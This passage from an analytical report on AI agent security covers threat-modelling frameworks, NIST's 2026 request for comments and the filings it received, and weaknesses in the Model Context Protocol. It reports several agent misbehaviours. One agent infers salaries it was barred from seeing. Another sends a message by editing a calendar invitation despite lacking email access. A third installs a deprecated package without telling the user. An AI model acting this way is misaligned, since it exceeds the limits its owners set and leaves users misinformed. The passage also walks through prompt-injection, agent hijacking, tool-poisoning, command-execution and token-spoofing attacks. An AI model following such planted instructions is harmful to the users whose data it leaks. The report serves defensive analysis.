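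CSA's MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is a method for listing the threats to a system. It divides the system into seven layers: the model, data operations, the agent framework, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of agents. An analyst looks for threats in each layer and then for threats that arise only between layers. The second search is more useful for the sales company because the wrong price starts in the data, passes from agent to agent and goes undetected in evaluation, so an analysis of any one of those layers might miss it.

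MAESTRO is only partly an alternative to OWASP's work. OWASP contributors have used it to extend an earlier list of 15 agent threats to 47 and to identify 12 further categories that existing lists underrepresented. A company could start with OWASP's ten headings and apply MAESTRO to the systems where a mistake would do the most harm.

Two analysts may get different results from the same method. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) partly tests this problem. It presents a MAESTRO-derived catalogue of 48 threats to AP2, a protocol that lets agents make payments. An automated tool using a different method then produced 124 threat scenarios in five runs, which matched 32 of the 48 threats fully or in part. That two-thirds overlap is respectable, but it may be higher because both methods used the same definitions of the system's security properties.

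In the same study, two experienced annotators classified 16 items and agreed on 15. One annotator gave all 16 items the same label, so the other only had to use that label 15 times, on any of the items, to produce this result. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is therefore zero. Both annotators may have been right, but the exercise cannot show that other experts would classify such threats the same way. Nguyen and colleagues report even less about their own scoring.

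### Scoring a governance framework on attacks

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) classifies the AI RMF as broad guidance and ATLAS as a knowledge base of individual techniques. This difference in purpose is a reason not to fault the AI RMF for not naming tool poisoning.

The "None" rating is still useful to a small company that adopts only the AI RMF, because it shows that staff won't learn from the framework which attacks to test for. The 48.7% score would mislead the same company, because most of it comes from general duties that someone with security knowledge has to translate into tests. "None" therefore describes the contents of the AI RMF more accurately, but neither score is good evidence of whether following the framework makes agents safer.

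Researchers could answer that question with an experiment in which several teams test the same office assistant, planted with a poisoned tool description, a forged task and an unreliable reviewer. Some teams would work from the AI RMF and its Generative AI Profile, some from ATLAS, some from both and some from neither, and the researchers would count the faults each team found. Nguyen and colleagues and Shen and colleagues instead compared documents with lists of threats. That takes much less work, but it cannot show whether a team following a general instruction to test security would have discovered the attack on its own.

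## NIST's request for gaps and the proposals to extend its framework, January to August 2026

CAISI, the NIST centre behind the agent hijacking experiment, asked the public in early 2026 how to secure agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 8 January, and comments closed on 9 March. NIST can use the answers to decide what guidance to write, but the request itself creates no rules.

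### What NIST asked

NIST defined an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools and some discretion in using them. It limited the request to systems whose actions make lasting changes outside themselves. That includes the office assistant, which sends messages, but excludes a program that only searches documents to answer questions.

The request focused on three kinds of risk: attacks through the data a model learns from or reads, models with deliberate backdoors, and models that cause harm by pursuing the wrong objective even though nobody has tampered with them. NIST set aside flaws that agents share with other software, giving weaknesses in authentication as an example. That boundary is reasonable for an AI centre, but it left the FastMCP consent flaw outside the request's main subject. The flaw was already outside ATLAS and NIST's own taxonomy of attacks.

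Question 2(e) came closest to asking about gaps. In it, NIST asked which cybersecurity guidelines and frameworks matter most for agents, how many developers follow them and what discourages the rest. It also asked whether existing best practices "may not be appropriate" for agents in some ways. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), the Technology Policy Institute think tank's review of the filings, describes NIST as asking whether its frameworks need agent-specific extensions. The actual question is narrower, because a practice can be unsuitable for agents even if nothing is missing from the framework that recommends it. NIST listed the AI RMF among its existing resources but did not ask what it omits, so respondents who thought it omitted something had to raise the point themselves.

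NIST also marked nine questions as priorities for respondents with little time. They included question 2(e), but not the questions on threats specific to multi-agent systems or on how agents interact with outside parties, including websites, login systems and other agents. The AI RMF and ATLAS offered little specific help in these areas, and a small organisation that followed NIST's advice would have skipped both questions.

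NIST received more than 930 comments from organisations and individuals, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam put the number of substantive comments at over 80. Most of the filers they list are companies and trade associations, many of which sell agents or products for securing them, so the number of filings supporting a proposal is poor evidence that it works. The filers agreed on more than their rhetoric suggests, since nearly all wanted NIST to build on what it already had. They disagreed mainly over how much NIST should specify.

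### Separate identities for agents

The OpenID Foundation, whose specifications underlie many of the web's login systems, submitted *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). Its contributors regard shared credentials as the most pressing threat to agents. When an employee gives an agent their own password or access token, every log records the agent's actions as the employee's. The contributors had seen private equity firms' assistants reading email and files under partners' logins, and insurers' agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters. The filing names none of these firms, so outsiders cannot judge how common the practice is.

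The Foundation's main recommendation is that each agent should have its own identity, linked to the person or organisation it acts for. It also wants access tokens that cover one operation and expire within minutes. Members had found companies storing tokens with four-month lifetimes for agents to use. In the sales office, the scheme could work like this:

1. A salesperson asks the assistant to prepare a quotation for one customer.
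2. The assistant identifies itself to a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools, and requests access to the customer database on the salesperson's behalf.
3. The gateway checks the assistant's identity, the salesperson's authority and the address of the database server.
4. It issues a token that lets the assistant read that customer's record for the next few minutes.
5. The database logs the query under both names, the assistant's and the salesperson's.
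6. To send the quotation, the assistant has to obtain a different token from the gateway.

An investigator could now distinguish the salesperson's actions from the assistant's. Anyone who stole the token would have little time to use it and could read only one record.

The stranger's email might still work. Once the model has accepted the email's instructions, the assistant asks the gateway for the largest customers' records. If sales staff may look those up, the gateway issues the token, because the request comes from a genuine agent acting for an authorised person. The scheme stops the theft only if the gateway ties each token to the task the salesperson set, and somebody has to work out in advance which records each task needs.

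The Foundation wants agents that work together to use tokens that record who started the request, and wants each handover to narrow the permissions. A messaging agent could then detect that a task had come from the mail agent rather than from a member of staff. The company's four-agent system lacked this defence, and neither the AI RMF nor ATLAS described it in any detail in March 2026.

The filing also proposes that tool suppliers publish signed statements of their addresses, capabilities and cryptographic keys, which agents would check against a list of trusted authorities. With this check, a user of postmark-mcp could have seen that Postmark had not signed it. The check is weaker against the currency converter, because its developer could sign a malicious description as easily as an honest one. The Foundation cites its own standard, OpenID Federation, as an example, and concedes that the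 standard does not address prompt injection.

Other groups also put identity first. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, the Better Identity Coalition wanted standard ways to distinguish between people, their authorised agents and malicious bots. Bot detectors mostly try to block automation and were not designed to recognise authorised agents.

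### Controls outside the model

Several companies wanted at least one safeguard that does not depend on the model's judgement. Wallsten and Oh Lam attribute this position to the search company Perplexity, the security companies Elastic and CrowdStrike, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Two policy groups, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time. CAISI's own earlier tests had also shown the attack success rate rising from 11% to 81%.

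Anthropic (2026) divided an agent into four layers: the model, its tools, the "harness" that runs the model in a loop, and the environment it all runs in. The same prompt injection does little harm in a closed environment with narrow permissions but a great deal where the agent can reach stored passwords. The company argued that buyers tend to ask whether an attacker can compromise the model when they should ask how much damage would follow.

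Limits can also apply within a tool. In Anthropic's example, an agent that makes payments might be allowed to pay only certain recipients. Anthropic, which developed MCP, acknowledged that protocols' support for such fine-grained limits was uneven.

Anthropic called the threats to agents "largely theoretical" and said it had drawn its list of them from research and red-teaming. That description was out of date for at least one threat on the list, compromised tools, because postmark-mcp had been copying real emails to its developer six months earlier.

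### Harm without an attacker

Anthropic also made the most direct claim of a gap in NIST's documents. It argued that NIST's AI security documents deal with outsiders who attack a system and people who misuse one, but have no category for an agent that does harm without being compromised or exceeding its permissions.

It gave three examples. In the first, a user asks an agent to delete the past month's emails and those from a particular sender, and it deletes both sets when the user meant only that sender's emails from the past month. In the second, an agent without email access sends a message by editing a calendar invitation. In the third, an agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information. The deletion example is weak because the agent followed the instruction as written. The salary example is much better because the agent produced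 information the company had tried to withhold from it. It had permission to read every document it used, so an access log would show nothing wrong.

NIST's guide to incident response, SP 800-61, defines a cybersecurity incident partly as something that happens "without lawful authority". An authorised agent arguably acts with that authority, so a security team that follows the definition might not investigate when the agent reveals the salaries. The guide's seven examples would not lead the team to investigate either, since each begins with an attacker. Microsoft raised the same problem with the definition, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam.

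The claim holds for the documents Anthropic examined, but the AI RMF was not one of them. The AI RMF's definition of risk covers the salary case, but only in general terms. NIST had also named the problem in its request, which included uncompromised models that pursue "misaligned objectives". It described the resulting harm as a threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The salary case fits that description awkwardly because the agent opened no forbidden file.

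In its April 2024 draft of the Generative AI Profile, NIST listed badly specified goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems under the risk it calls human-AI configuration. Anthropic found that the final version, published in July, restricts that risk to matters such as over-reliance and emotional attachment. NIST therefore removed the profile's most relevant passage on this problem a few months before MCP appeared.

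Anthropic asked for shared definitions before any new rules. It conceded that no definition could settle every case, because the same unexpected shortcut may be resourceful at one company and harmful at another.

### Extending the AI RMF

Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common request, made by Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations among others, was for NIST to extend its existing documents rather than create a new framework for agents. The Cybersecurity Coalition, a group of security companies, called agents an evolution of AI and not a new paradigm. Its members still wanted guidance on what is different about agents, in particular how one can chain actions across several systems. The coalition therefore disputes the need for a new framework but accepts that the existing text is too general in places.

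TechNet (2026), a lobbying group for technology executives, made unusually specific requests about the AI RMF. It asked NIST to define agents in current and future versions and to cover six named subjects. It did not draft wording or assign the subjects to subcategories, but each fits naturally into the existing structure.

| Subject | Closest AI RMF subcategory | What an agent-specific version could require of the office assistant |
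|---|---|---|
| Permission scope | Map 4.2, controls on components | A list of the records it may read and the people it may write to |
| Credential management | Map 4.2, controls on components | Its own login in place of a salesperson's |
| Memory and state | Measure 2.7, security evaluation | A test that plants a hostile instruction in its saved notes |
| Runtime monitoring | Measure 2.4, monitoring in production | An alert when it reads far more records than a quotation needs |
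| Containment | Manage 2.4, disengaging a system | A way to cut off its messaging tool at once |
| Audit logging | Manage 4.3, tracking incidents and errors | A record of what the model had read before it sent each message |

Permission scope shows how much the wording could matter. Under the current Map 4.2, the sales company's officer could record that the messaging server comes from an approved supplier and uses an encrypted connection. That is an internal control on a component, so the officer could reasonably consider the duty met.

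An agent-specific version would also require the officer to decide who may receive messages. If the officer allows only addresses already in the customer database, the stranger's email can still mislead the model, and the assistant can still look up the largest customers, but the attack fails because the messaging server rejects the stranger's address. Sales staff need to write to new customers, so the company would have to let a person approve unfamiliar addresses, and a busy salesperson might approve the wrong one. The rule also wouldn't stop a dishonest existing customer, whose address is already in the database.

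NIST could add such a requirement without rewriting the AI RMF, by publishing a profile that attaches suggested actions to the existing subcategories. The Cloud Security Alliance has already drafted a profile for agents. The suggestions would be voluntary, but they would help the officer by turning "controls for components" into a question about the assistant that has a definite answer.

Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the defence company Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, asked in their filings for shared resources beyond NIST's own documents, such as an extension of ATLAS and a public database of AI vulnerabilities. NIST could support work on ATLAS, but MITRE decides what goes into it.

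### Arguments against detailed rules

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology firms, wanted the government to state the safety outcomes it requires and leave the methods to developers. CCIA (2026) pointed to aviation, where US regulators have moved towards performance-based rules. TechNet used the same comparison and warned against "premature, overly prescriptive, or one-size-fits-all requirements". Two banking associations similarly asked for voluntary guidance that favours no particular technology, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026).

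This position has some force because companies are still trying out very different designs for agents. Anthropic noted that a compromise can spread from one agent to the next in a multi-agent system, but that such a system can also contain it by giving untrusted material to an agent with few permissions. A rule written for one design could discourage companies from using a safer one.

However, a rule about outcomes needs a way to measure them, and the same organisations say that agent security lacks one. CCIA says methods for evaluating agents are in their infancy. Anthropic reports that there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security has improved, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) also describes agents as hard to evaluate. If NIST had asked developers to keep successful hijackings below 20%, the agent in CAISI's experiment would have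 passed with the old attacks and failed badly with the new ones.

A rule about methods can be easier to check. The OpenID Foundation wanted NIST to set maximum lifetimes for tokens, which any auditor could check by reading the expiry time. An agent that works on one task for a day would have to renew its access repeatedly, and an agent under an attacker's control could renew it too, but the rule would still eliminate the four-month tokens. For now, a few specific rules like this look more practical than a general duty to achieve security that nobody can yet measure.

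The industry also feared detailed rules on human approval. CCIA wanted approval only for important or irreversible actions, such as money transfers. Anthropic warned of consent fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they approve them without reading. Its research on Claude Code, its coding agent, found that experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users did, but also interrupted it more often. The company concluded that oversight had moved to a different point in the work rather than declined.

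That finding may not apply to a sales office. A programmer can watch an agent edit files and undo a bad change, but an email can't be recalled once the assistant sends it. Neither filing opposes approval in such a case. Anthropic recommends that agents pause before actions that are hard to reverse, and emailing customer data to an unknown address is a clear example.

### What NIST set in motion

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, while the request was still open. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the aim as agents that people adopt with confidence, that act securely for their users and that work with one another. ANSI, which coordinates US standards, lists three parts in *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026): industry-led standards, protocols maintained by open-source communities,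 and research on agent security and identity. NIST promised guidelines and other results in the following months. Its web page for the programme, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, includes "gap analyses" in the standards work. The law firm Pillsbury also reported plans for listening sessions in April on barriers to AI adoption.

The launch gave the office's security officer nothing to apply. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds working examples of security systems with commercial products, published a more concrete document. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. The draft was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April. If the project goes ahead, it will end with a guide containing example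 systems that companies can copy.

Booth and colleagues listed MCP first among the standards they were considering, followed by OAuth and others for issuing identities and controlling access. They also planned to use NIST's guidance on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. The project could therefore cover the weaknesses in logins and tokens that CAISI's request largely set aside.

They were interested in five areas: identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the people they act for, logging what they do, and tracking where their instructions and data come from. Tracking is the most useful of these against the stranger's email, because an identity check alone would let through the request for customer records. If the host labelled that request as coming from outside mail, it could refuse the query or ask the salesperson first.

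In the draft, Booth and colleagues asked how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The same difficulty limits the token scheme in the sales office. They also asked how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent has put together from several sources, and whether the user is entitled to see the result. Anthropic filed its salary example, which describes the same problem, a month later. NIST staff had therefore already noticed the problem, even though NIST's published security documents had no category for it.

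The first version of the project would cover only agents inside an organisation. The office assistant fits well, since managing an employee's calendar is one of the suggested uses. Booth and colleagues left outside agents from untrusted sources for later, which excludes a customer's purchasing agent that writes to the assistant. The OpenID Foundation and the Better Identity Coalition both regarded dealings with such agents as a central problem. Starting inside one company is sensible because a single administrator controls every login there, but it postpones the harder case of outside agents.

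### Control overlays

NIST's other project builds on SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. A control overlay selects controls from the catalogue for one kind of system and adds guidance on applying them. NIST announced a plan for several AI overlays in *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* and invited outsiders to help develop them through Slack. The 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems, for generative and predictive AI, and for developers.

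Ee and colleagues asked in 2023 for a catalogue of AI controls modelled on SP 800-53, and overlays would supply much of that without requiring a new catalogue. SP 800-53 already has a control, Information Flow Enforcement (AC-4), under which an organisation decides which information may pass between which systems. In the office, the dangerous flow runs from the mailbox through the model to the database, and out through the messaging tool. An agent overlay could state that AC-4 applies to this whole path, including the text in the model's context. The officer would then have to decide whether an assistant that has just read a stranger's email may send out customer data. A team that already uses SP 800-53 would also know how to document and audit that decision.

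Someone would still have to build the control that an overlay specifies. A conventional firewall can block a connection between computers, but it cannot identify which sentence in a model's context led to a tool call. Booth and colleagues' work on tracking data could supply that information, so the two projects depend on each other.

Progress on the overlays has been slow. NIST's project page still listed both agent overlays among its "proposed use cases". The page offered an annotated outline for predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast).

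NIST was also working on a Cyber AI Profile, which adapts its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* described the first version as a preliminary draft, with comments due by 30 January 2026. The article said a fuller draft was expected later in the year. TechNet asked for agents to appear explicitly in this profile too.

| Work | Stage | Use to the office's security officer |
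|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0, Generative AI Profile and AI 100-2 | Published between 2023 and 2025 | General duties, a prompt to test for injections, and a taxonomy of attacks |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, with a fuller one expected in 2026 | Provisional guidance on AI and cybersecurity |
| Agent identity and authorisation | Draft concept paper of February 2026, with a practical guide planned | Candidate standards and a good list of questions |
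| Single-agent and multi-agent overlays | Proposed in a 2025 concept paper | An indication of what NIST intends to cover |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Programme launched in February 2026 | None until it produces guidance |

### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

NIST is not a regulator, and its AI RMF is voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that voluntary frameworks seldom remain voluntary in practice. They expect courts to use a NIST standard for agents as a measure of reasonable care in negligence cases, government buyers to write it into contracts, and insurers to consider it when they decide whom to cover. They cite no case about an agent.

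Some groups that asked for voluntary guidance and opposed mandates still wanted NIST's guidance to influence regulators or buyers. CCIA cites an article by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, on how NIST's Cybersecurity Framework relates to the commission's work on data security. CCIA treats such frameworks as a baseline for accountability and wants the government to use its purchasing power to favour secure products. TechNet wanted CAISI to refer to agreed standards in procurement guidance. The banking associations told NIST that its guidance could "support compliance with legal and regulatory obligations", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

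An omission from a framework matters more once a contract refers to that framework. Suppose a government agency will buy from the sales company only if it follows the AI RMF. An auditor turns the subcategories into a checklist and asks for evidence under each. The officer provides an inventory of suppliers, a security test report and a policy on human oversight. No subcategory mentions agents that use a person's login, so the auditor does not ask about them, and the assistant keeps querying the database under a salesperson's login. The agency, and perhaps later an insurer, relies on an audit that did not examine this weakness. A good auditor might find it anyway, but the company might not hire one, because it would choose partly on price.

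Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the difficulty. CAISI calls the attack in the stranger's email agent hijacking, MITRE classifies it as indirect prompt injection, and OWASP lists it as Agent Goal Hijack. A supplier may test its product against OWASP's list and sell it to a company whose auditor uses NIST's documents. Someone then has to decide whether the two sets of results cover the same attacks, and the previous winter's scoring studies showed how much such judgements can differ. Shared terms of the kind Anthropic requested would help even if NIST added no new duties.

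Standards that are too specific can also do damage. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that if NIST chose one design for agent identity, every other company would have to build around it, and the firm behind the design would gain a lasting advantage. They say only the App Association, which represents small developers, directly raised the effect on competition, but TechNet made a related objection to "pay to play" identity schemes that small firms and open-source projects could not afford. Anthropic objected to intermediaries that block or charge agents by default once the agents identify themselves, because developers would then have a reason to hide what their agents are. That incentive is real, although Anthropic has an interest in the issue because it sells agents that browse the web.

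### Lasting principles and lists of attacks

People who defend the AI RMF's general wording argue that it will outlast any list of attacks. They can point to ATLAS, where MITRE replaced the technique name "LLM Plugin Compromise" in less than two years. The AI RMF's duty to keep track of third-party components was written before MCP existed, yet it would have helped a company find postmark-mcp. Anthropic made a version of this argument, warning that a specific technical requirement for agents could easily be too narrow to be widely useful.

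But a framework's wording can also last because it requires very little. The requirement to evaluate "security and resilience" will still apply in ten years, whatever the attacks are, but it won't prepare an officer who has never heard of tool poisoning to deal with it. The Cybersecurity Coalition supports technology-neutral principles, but it also warned that rarely updated frameworks will struggle to keep up with agents. It wanted NIST to issue guidance early and revise it often.

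NIST can keep the AI RMF general and put the details in profiles and overlays, which it can update more often. The weakness of this arrangement is that the details can come late. NIST proposed its agent overlays only after MCP's release, and until it finishes them, companies have only the general text without the agent-specific guidance.

Some useful rules are specific without naming any attack. For example, a company could require an agent that has read outside material to get a person's approval before sending customer data anywhere. The rule would apply to an instruction in an email, a planted document or the currency converter's description, and probably to the next route researchers find. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which copied messages after approval.

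## The rewritten Model Context Protocol and its new weak points, April to November 2026

On 7 January 2026, the day before NIST's request for comments appeared in the Federal Register, OX Security contacted Anthropic about the way MCP starts servers on a user's own machine. Anthropic replied that the protocol was meant to work this way. OX published its findings in mid-April. On 28 July the protocol's maintainers released the largest revision of MCP since its launch, but it did not change how MCP starts these servers.

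### A command in a configuration file

To start a local MCP server, the host reads a command, such as "python myapp.py", from its configuration file and passes it to MCP's software development kit (SDK), the ready-made code that most developers build on. The SDK has the operating system run the command, then communicates with the new program over its standard input and output, an arrangement called STDIO.

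The SDK does not check that the command starts an MCP server. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this an architectural decision rather than a coding error. If the command deletes files, the computer runs it before the SDK reports that no server answered.

This is harmless while the machine's owner writes the entry. If the sales company's administrator enters the command for the currency converter and nobody else can edit the file, an attacker gains nothing. The danger comes from products that let other people fill in the command. FastMCP and the MCP adapters of LangChain, another popular framework, passed commands through to the SDK unchanged, so products built on them inherited the behaviour. OX Security describes attacks on four products:

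- LangFlow, a tool owned by IBM, gave a session token to anyone who asked. An attacker could use the token to add a server entry and take over the machine without logging in. OX found 915 copies of LangFlow open to the internet.
- Letta AI offered only remote connections on its settings page, but its servers still accepted local ones. OX altered a request on its way to Letta and ran commands on the company's production servers.
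- Flowise had anticipated the problem. It permitted only certain commands and removed special characters. One permitted command was npx, which downloads and runs packages, and npx has an option that runs any other command.
- Windsurf, a coding agent, read a web page with hidden instructions and edited its own MCP configuration. The new entry ran immediately.

OX calls the Windsurf attack "zero-click", although in its own account the victim first visits the attacker's site and copies a prompt from it. The victim does not have to approve the edit, so there is no confirmation step at which they could stop the attack.

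OX also ran commands on six live platforms and got a malicious test server into nine of the 11 registries it tried. These results are solid, but the headline figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers are much weaker evidence because they include installations where only the owner can write the command.

### The maintainers' response

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the developer of a rival agent gateway, quotes the replies OX received. Anthropic wrote that "this design does represent a secure default". LangChain made application authors responsible for checking input, and FastMCP did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. Google called it a known issue in its Gemini command-line tool and planned no early fix. Anthropic did change its security guidance to recommend using STDIO adapters "with caution". SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in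 MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* points to GitHub as an exception in OX's tests, and as proof that checks at installation are possible.

OX wanted Anthropic to change the SDK itself so that every product built on it would benefit. Its proposals included a list of permitted commands, an opt-in setting for running arbitrary commands, and "manifest-only" execution in place of free-form command strings.

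Hirschberg (2026), the technology chief of a security company, makes the best argument for Anthropic's position in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*. The paper points out that many developer tools run commands from files. Jupyter, which data scientists use to run code, starts whatever program a settings file specifies. The version-control system Git runs scripts from a folder called "hooks", and nobody considers that a flaw. But it was a serious vulnerability when a crafted repository could write its own script into that folder while being copied. On this view, the faults lay in LangFlow and Letta, which let strangers write the command, and not in MCP.

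Flowise is the difficult case for this argument because its developers tried to check the input. Their filter was poor because it allowed npx, which is designed to run arbitrary packages. But many legitimate MCP servers start through npx, so a list of permitted programs in Anthropic's SDK would probably have included it too and left the same vulnerability. A fixed list of complete commands would have prevented this. Anthropic could reasonably have made such a list the default and let developers opt out.

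Hirschberg also concedes that agents have changed the problem. Developers of these tools assumed that a person would review a configuration file before anything ran it, but a hijacked agent can now write the file itself. He recommends the method of direnv, a tool that asks for approval again whenever the file's contents change. Invariant Labs had proposed much the same approach for tool descriptions a year earlier.

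### What changed on 28 July

Until July, a remote server could issue a session identifier after the opening "initialize" exchange, and the client attached it to each later request. A busy service runs many copies of its server, so each client had to keep reaching the copy that had issued its identifier, unless all the copies shared a store of sessions.

Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the end of the opening exchange and the session. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's details, so any copy of the server can answer it. A server that needs to keep information between calls gives the model a short identifier called a handle, such as a shopping basket's number, which the model includes in the next call.

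The same approach applies when a server needs an answer from the user mid-task. The server replies that it needs more input and attaches a data block called "requestState", which records how far the task has got. The client collects the answer, then resends the original request with the answer and the block.

The revision tightened MCP's existing use of OAuth for authorisation. One change addresses a "mix-up" attack. Suppose the currency converter's developer runs a malicious login service. When a salesperson connects the assistant to the converter, that service forwards the browser to the login page for the customer database. The salesperson logs in, and the assistant sends the resulting code to the converter's login service, which it treats as the code's source. This gives the attacker a code for the database. Under the new rules, a login service should include its own name in the response,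 and a client such as the assistant must compare any name it receives with the one it expected. If the database's login service omits its name, the client may for now proceed without the check.

The revision also made the MCP Apps and Tasks extensions official. MCP Apps lets a server supply a form or dashboard that the host displays inside the conversation, and Tasks lets a server run long jobs in the background.

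Finally, the maintainers adopted a deprecation policy that requires a feature to be marked as deprecated for at least 12 months before they can remove it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, there was no formal policy before, and breaking changes could arrive without warning. The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) lists several features as deprecated, including Roots, which clients use to tell a server which folders to work in, and client self-registration, which made the confused deputy attack on OAuth proxies possible.

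### Which older weaknesses went away

Attackers can no longer steal an MCP session identifier and use it to impersonate a user, because the new version has none. Servers can now ask a user for input only while handling a request, a restriction that an earlier version only recommended. A malicious converter could still ask for a password, but only while handling the salesperson's request to convert a price.

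Some accounts give the revision too much credit. *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri for the network company Akamai, describes a forced move to the stricter OAuth 2.1 rules, but the changelog lists no such change from the previous version. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* corrects a similar belief that the revision introduced the requirement for tokens to work for only one server, which MCP already had before July.

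The confused deputy attack also still applies to proxies, according to the protocol's updated security guidance, even though self-registration is deprecated. The changelog lists no restrictions on the commands that start local servers or on suppliers' free-text descriptions of their tools, so a poisoned description works as well in the new version as in the old.

### State in the client's hands

Most warnings about the new version came before it was final. Pik (2026) wrote *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* for the security company Backslash on 28 May, and SiliconANGLE's *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (2026) dates Akamai's analysis to 25 June. Backslash and Akamai both sell protection against the problems they describe, and neither demonstrated an attack on a working server. Their warnings are predictions, though most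 concern mistakes web developers have made for decades.

The most important weak point concerns requestState. In the May draft, Model Context Protocol (2026) gave the example of a tool that asks "Delete 3 files?" The state block in the example is unsigned text in a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. It contains a step number and the file names a, b and c. A dishonest client could answer yes and return a block with different file names. If the server deletes whatever the block lists, the attacker could destroy files belonging to another customer of the same service.

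A server can prevent this by signing the block, tying it to one user and rejecting it if anything has changed. Zavodchik and colleagues note that the specification tells developers to verify the block's integrity but leaves the method to them.

Handles have a related weakness. The old session identifier travelled in a part of the message that the model never saw, but a handle appears in the conversation, which a salesperson might paste into a support ticket. Pik warns that anyone with the string can gain access, and Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, likewise treats a handle as a valid credential. This is true only of servers that accept the handle as proof of identity. If the database server also checks that the person making the request owns the record, a stolen handle does not give access to it.

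An attacker can also plant a handle, for example by sending an email that gives the assistant the number of a draft quotation the attacker created on a shared quotation service. If the assistant adds a customer's details to the draft, the attacker can open it and read them. The same ownership check would stop this, because the salesperson does not own the attacker's draft.

### Headers, metadata and borrowed interfaces

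Under the new version, a client copies the operation and the tool's name into the headers of each web request, so that a gateway can decide whether to allow the call without having to read the request body. An attacker could put "read_price" in the header and "export_customers" in the body, so that the gateway would approve a price lookup but the server would export customer data. The maintainers foresaw this, and the new version requires servers to reject requests whose headers and body disagree. The attack therefore works only if the server breaks this rule or a second program behind the gateway reads only the body.

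Developers can also copy a tool's inputs into headers. If one of those inputs is a password, every proxy and log along the route may record it, even without an attack.

Injected metadata is a simpler problem. Each request has a "_meta" field for the client's details, and the client can add others. Zavodchik and colleagues give the example of a client that declares itself an authenticated administrator. Nothing in the field proves the claim, so a server that uses it to decide who may read what lets attackers choose their own access.

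MCP Apps create a risk for people as well as for software. The currency converter could display a panel that looks exactly like the company's login page. The host shows the panel in a sandboxed frame, which isolates its code from the rest of the application, and any tool call from the panel needs the usual approval, but a salesperson could still type a password into it. A legitimate server can cause the same harm if it stores text from strangers and displays it without removing hidden scripts. Pik also fears that code could escape the frame and reach a programmer's files, but cites no case of this happening.

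Pik's warning about Roots is the least convincing. Roots still works during the deprecation period and only ever listed the folders a server should use, whereas Pik describes it as a structural barrier that kept servers to those folders until the revision removed it. Pik's main example is an agent that opened 340 unrelated files, including stored passwords, while preparing a report. This happened before the revision, when Roots was fully supported, so it is better evidence that operators should restrict file access through the operating system.

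Long-running tasks let a client use one small request to start a resource-intensive job, then disconnect and leave the server to finish it. Capping the number of jobs per user would limit the damage.

### Servers that nobody maintains

A revised protocol helps only where people run software that is still maintained. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reported on 3 November that coding agents were installing MCP servers whose maintainers had abandoned them. Researchers at Glow Labs found this by reviewing transcripts of real coding sessions. In a typical case, a developer asked for "a GitHub MCP", and the agent installed an old example from Anthropic instead of the server that GitHub maintains.

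Glow Labs examined only sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the name from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package by name. Because the sample left out all other sessions, the 98% figure does not measure how often agents choose abandoned servers. The pattern appeared in several agents, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

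The old servers contain four serious flaws. The worst is in a server that lets an agent operate a browser. A prompt injection can make this server start any program on the computer, even if the developer approved only web browsing. Glow Labs knew of no attacks using the flaw. The maintainers had archived the code in May 2025 and told the researchers that they would not fix it.

People and agents have nevertheless downloaded the abandoned packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. Deprecation warnings may not help much. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received the message "This package is deprecated", installed it anyway and did not tell the user.

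Conventional checks also miss these servers. Agents often start them through npx, so they never appear in the component list that a security scanner reads. An officer who keeps the supplier inventory described in the AI RMF would have to check the agents' configuration files as well as purchase records. Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow Labs would like agent makers to refuse abandoned servers, but notes that this protects users only if every maker does it.

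### How quickly a protocol outdates a catalogue

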